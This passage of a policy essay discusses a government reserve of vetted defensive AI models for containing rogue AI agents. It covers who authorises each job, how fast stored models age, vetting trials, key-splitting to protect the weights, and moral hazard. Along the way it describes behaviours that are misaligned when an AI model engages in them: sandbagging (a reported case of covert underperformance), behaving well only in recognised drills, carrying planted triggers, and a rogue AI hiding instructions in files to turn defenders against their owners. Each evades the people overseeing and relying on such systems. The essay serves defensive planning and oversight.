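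The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. It would be less useful to a hospital attacked by someone else's agents, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. Its definitions also leave out a case that an agency with a reserve would need to plan for separately. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If a rogue AI hid instructions in a file and turned a defender against its owners, the defender would be following an attacker's instructions, so its own misbehaviour would not fit the definition.

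The guidance that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* recommends testing controls with both people and AI, and using AI as the mock attacker only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. Johnson reads the guidance more broadly, as a warning against relying only on AI to watch AI. That warning would have been timely. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

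The closest thing to an official reserve of defensive AI is an idea in the US government's AI Action Plan. According to slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), the plan assigns NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including "fly-away kits". Responders carry these kits to a victim's site. A kit containing a vetted model that works offline would be a portable reserve, useful to a hospital whose network was down.

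Industry has concentrated on tools for everyday use. Nvidia's open-source platform, which Jensen Huang announced in September, covers detection and part of containment for companies that install it. Outsiders can look for faults in its code, but a rogue AI could study the code too, or move to machines that don't run it. Companies would still have to vet the models they used as monitors and decide who may order a quarantine. Bomey and Sabin describe an industry proposal for preserving records of AI incidents, like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would help with attribution.

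OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes giving defenders access to advanced AI during what it calls a "defender's window", a brief period in which they may have the advantage. OpenAI would benefit from selling them the models, but the proposal is still useful for a reserve because a rogue AI can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. Something like it may now exist. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A channel lets one government warn the other that an attack is not deliberate, but it doesn't give the other any reason to believe the warning or allow either side's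 defending AI to enter the other's networks. The two governments could practice sharing evidence, such as the fingerprint of an escaped model's weights, before a crisis in which they suspect each other.

### Who would authorise its use

A tested defensive model can't help in a crisis if nobody has the authority to switch it on. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators can install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but that deliberate measures against a hostile AI need authority at the level of national security. On December 3, after intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure, CISA urged organisations to adopt faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorisation (Eddy 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

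Approval could depend on how much harm a disloyal or mistaken defender could do in each job. The table shows one possible arrangement for the hospital reserve.

| Job | Who approves it | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Read copies of logs | The hospital, in a contract signed beforehand | When the investigation closes |
| Disconnect machines on an agreed list | The hospital beforehand; an officer on call can reverse it | After 24 hours, unless the officer renews it |
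| Delete copies of the rogue AI | The hospital and a national official, for each batch of machines | When the batch is finished |
| Enter machines without the owner's consent | A court or minister, under a law passed beforehand | After a few hours, unless two officials renew it |

Most of the work would fall in the first two rows, where the officer on call wouldn't need anyone's permission. The last row is much harder, especially for machines abroad. Gruetzemacher points out that dealing with an AI entrenched around the world would take either international coordination or violations of national sovereignty. Governments could agree beforehand that each would run the hunt on its own territory, perhaps with a tool they had all inspected. That would leave out countries that refused to sign, and a rogue AI would have good reason to move to them.

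Governments also have to decide which of their offices is in charge. In the United States, CISA would be an obvious candidate for civilian networks, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that it was involved in the government's latest AI security project. Inside companies, the October guidance wants senior executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That suits a restart, which can wait, but a pause may be urgent, so executives would do better to decide the conditions for it in advance and let the person on call act.

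Arranging access takes longer than most people would expect. RAND's players noted that the government has limited ability to see what an AI is doing on private networks and would depend on the owners for information. Suppose an agency needs agreements with 500 hospital groups, covering patient records, liability and what the defender may access or change. If each agreement takes a lawyer two days, twenty lawyers would need ten weeks. Model developers would also have to agree in advance to let the reserve run their models without the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's responders.

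### How quickly a stored model ages

Newer models overtake a stored one. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model that leads when the agency chooses it would be about 7 points behind after six months. A model can also lose the lead much faster, as when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November and passed GPT-6 Astra's record of 169.

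The age of the reserve depends on how long vetting takes and how often the agency replaces its models. If vetting takes three months and the agency replaces the model every six, the model on duty is between three and nine months behind the best one, or roughly 4 to 10 points. Replacing it every three months would cap the lag at six months. The lag could not fall below the three months that vetting takes unless developers gave the agency new models before releasing them.

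More computing power can make up for some of a defensive model's lag. By the rough exchange rate used earlier, a model three months behind would need about 2 to 5 times the rogue AI's computing power to match it. A model nine months behind would need 5 to 160 times as much, and defenders could not count on having a reserve large enough for the upper end of that range.

The lag matters most when the model has to hunt an adaptive opponent. A year-old model can still read logs, compare files and write repairs for published flaws, and the agency can give it current lists of flaws and attack methods to consult. Some changes to its instructions would require new tests, but much smaller ones than a new model would need.

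Older models also have an advantage, because people discover a model's faults by using it. A reserve that accepted new models after a month would have taken in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI reported its covert underperformance. The agency could therefore give broad permissions only to older models with long records and limit the newest ones to reading and advising. The drawback is that the newest model might spot an intruder that the older one missed and have no power to act against it.

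### Faults that early vetting would miss

More time allows more trials, which are good at ruling out common faults. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a fault. With six-hour drills and 100 copies running at once, those runs would take about a week. Ruling out a fault that appears once in 100,000 runs with the same confidence would take about two years, and by then the model would be obsolete.

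Trials cannot find a fault they never trigger, however many are run, and a misaligned model that recognised the drills could behave well until the real attack. One answer is to run drills on live networks and start real operations in the same way, so that models have difficulty telling them apart. But a defender that suspected that every emergency was a drill might be as reckless as Anthropic's models were when they mistook real systems for a simulation. The agency would have to train and grade its models as if damage in a drill were as serious as damage in a hospital.

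Supporters of a reserve can accept that testing will miss some faults. An agency can estimate how many by planting known faults in test models every year, and can set the reserve's permissions accordingly. If testers catch only a third of the planted faults, it is sensible to restrict the reserve to reading logs and quarantining machines, where an undetected fault does limited harm, and to leave deletion to an ordinary program.

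### Protecting the reserve

A reserve would attract thieves, since a model that can break into computers and has no safeguards is valuable to criminals, hostile states and a rogue AI. The danger depends mostly on what the agency stores. Models that read logs and write repairs would give a thief little that public open-weight models don't already offer. A finished hunter/killer AI would be a weapon, so the agency might be wiser to prepare only the practice ground, the tests and the legal authority for one.

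Encryption would protect the weights if no single person could unlock them. Suppose five officials each hold part of the key, and any three parts are enough. If each official has an independent 10% chance of being out of reach, at least three will be available 99% of the time, compared with 59% if all five parts were needed. If each has an independent 5% chance of giving their part to an impostor, an attacker has about a 0.1% chance of collecting three. The real chance could be higher because the same convincing request might fool several officials, so they would have to practise refusing such requests.

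Tampering is harder to notice than theft. The agency could record each model's fingerprint on paper when vetting ends and check the model against it before every use. This would reveal any later change to the weights, but not a hidden trigger that was already there. An AI that worked inside the developer before going rogue might have planted one, which is another reason to hold a model from a second company.

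### Whether to publish the plans

Generous and colleagues worry that developers train AI on methods for detecting malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. They compare this to handing an adversary "our war plans". For example, the three agencies released their October guidance with a marking that allows unrestricted sharing. Developers could leave such documents out of training data, but an escaped agent with internet access could still look them up.

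Secrecy also causes problems, because hospitals can't rehearse a plan they haven't seen, foreign governments won't trust a tool they can't inspect, and outside experts can't point out mistakes. Cryptographers have long handled this by designing systems that stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. A reserve could take a similar approach. The agency could publish who has authority, which jobs AI may do, and when permission expires. It could keep the alarm thresholds, the drill scenarios, and the choice of model on duty secret, so that a rogue AI wouldn't know which signs would give it away.

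### Whether readiness would encourage risk

A developer that expects someone else to deal with a rogue AI may take less care to prevent one. If a reserve stops one rogue AI in three and developers behave as before, the number that succeed falls by a third. But if the reserve makes developers less careful and 50% more rogue AIs appear, just as many succeed as without the reserve, and any larger increase leaves people worse off.

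Nobody knows how much a reserve of defensive AI would weaken developers' caution. They already have strong reasons to avoid an escape, which may keep the effect small. But a company deciding whether to release a borderline model might well cite the reserve as a reason to release it. Regulators could forbid that by requiring developers to show that a model is safe without the reserve. They could also charge developers for the reserve according to the risk of their models, as insurers do.

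An agency with a capable defender on standby might also be tempted to use it against ordinary criminals, and then against a foreign government's hackers, until the defender had standing access to networks all over the country. Each use would add to the defender's record, but would also give it more chances to cause damage and opponents more chances to study it. The law that creates the reserve would therefore need to list the emergencies in which officials may use it and require them to report each use to people outside the agency.
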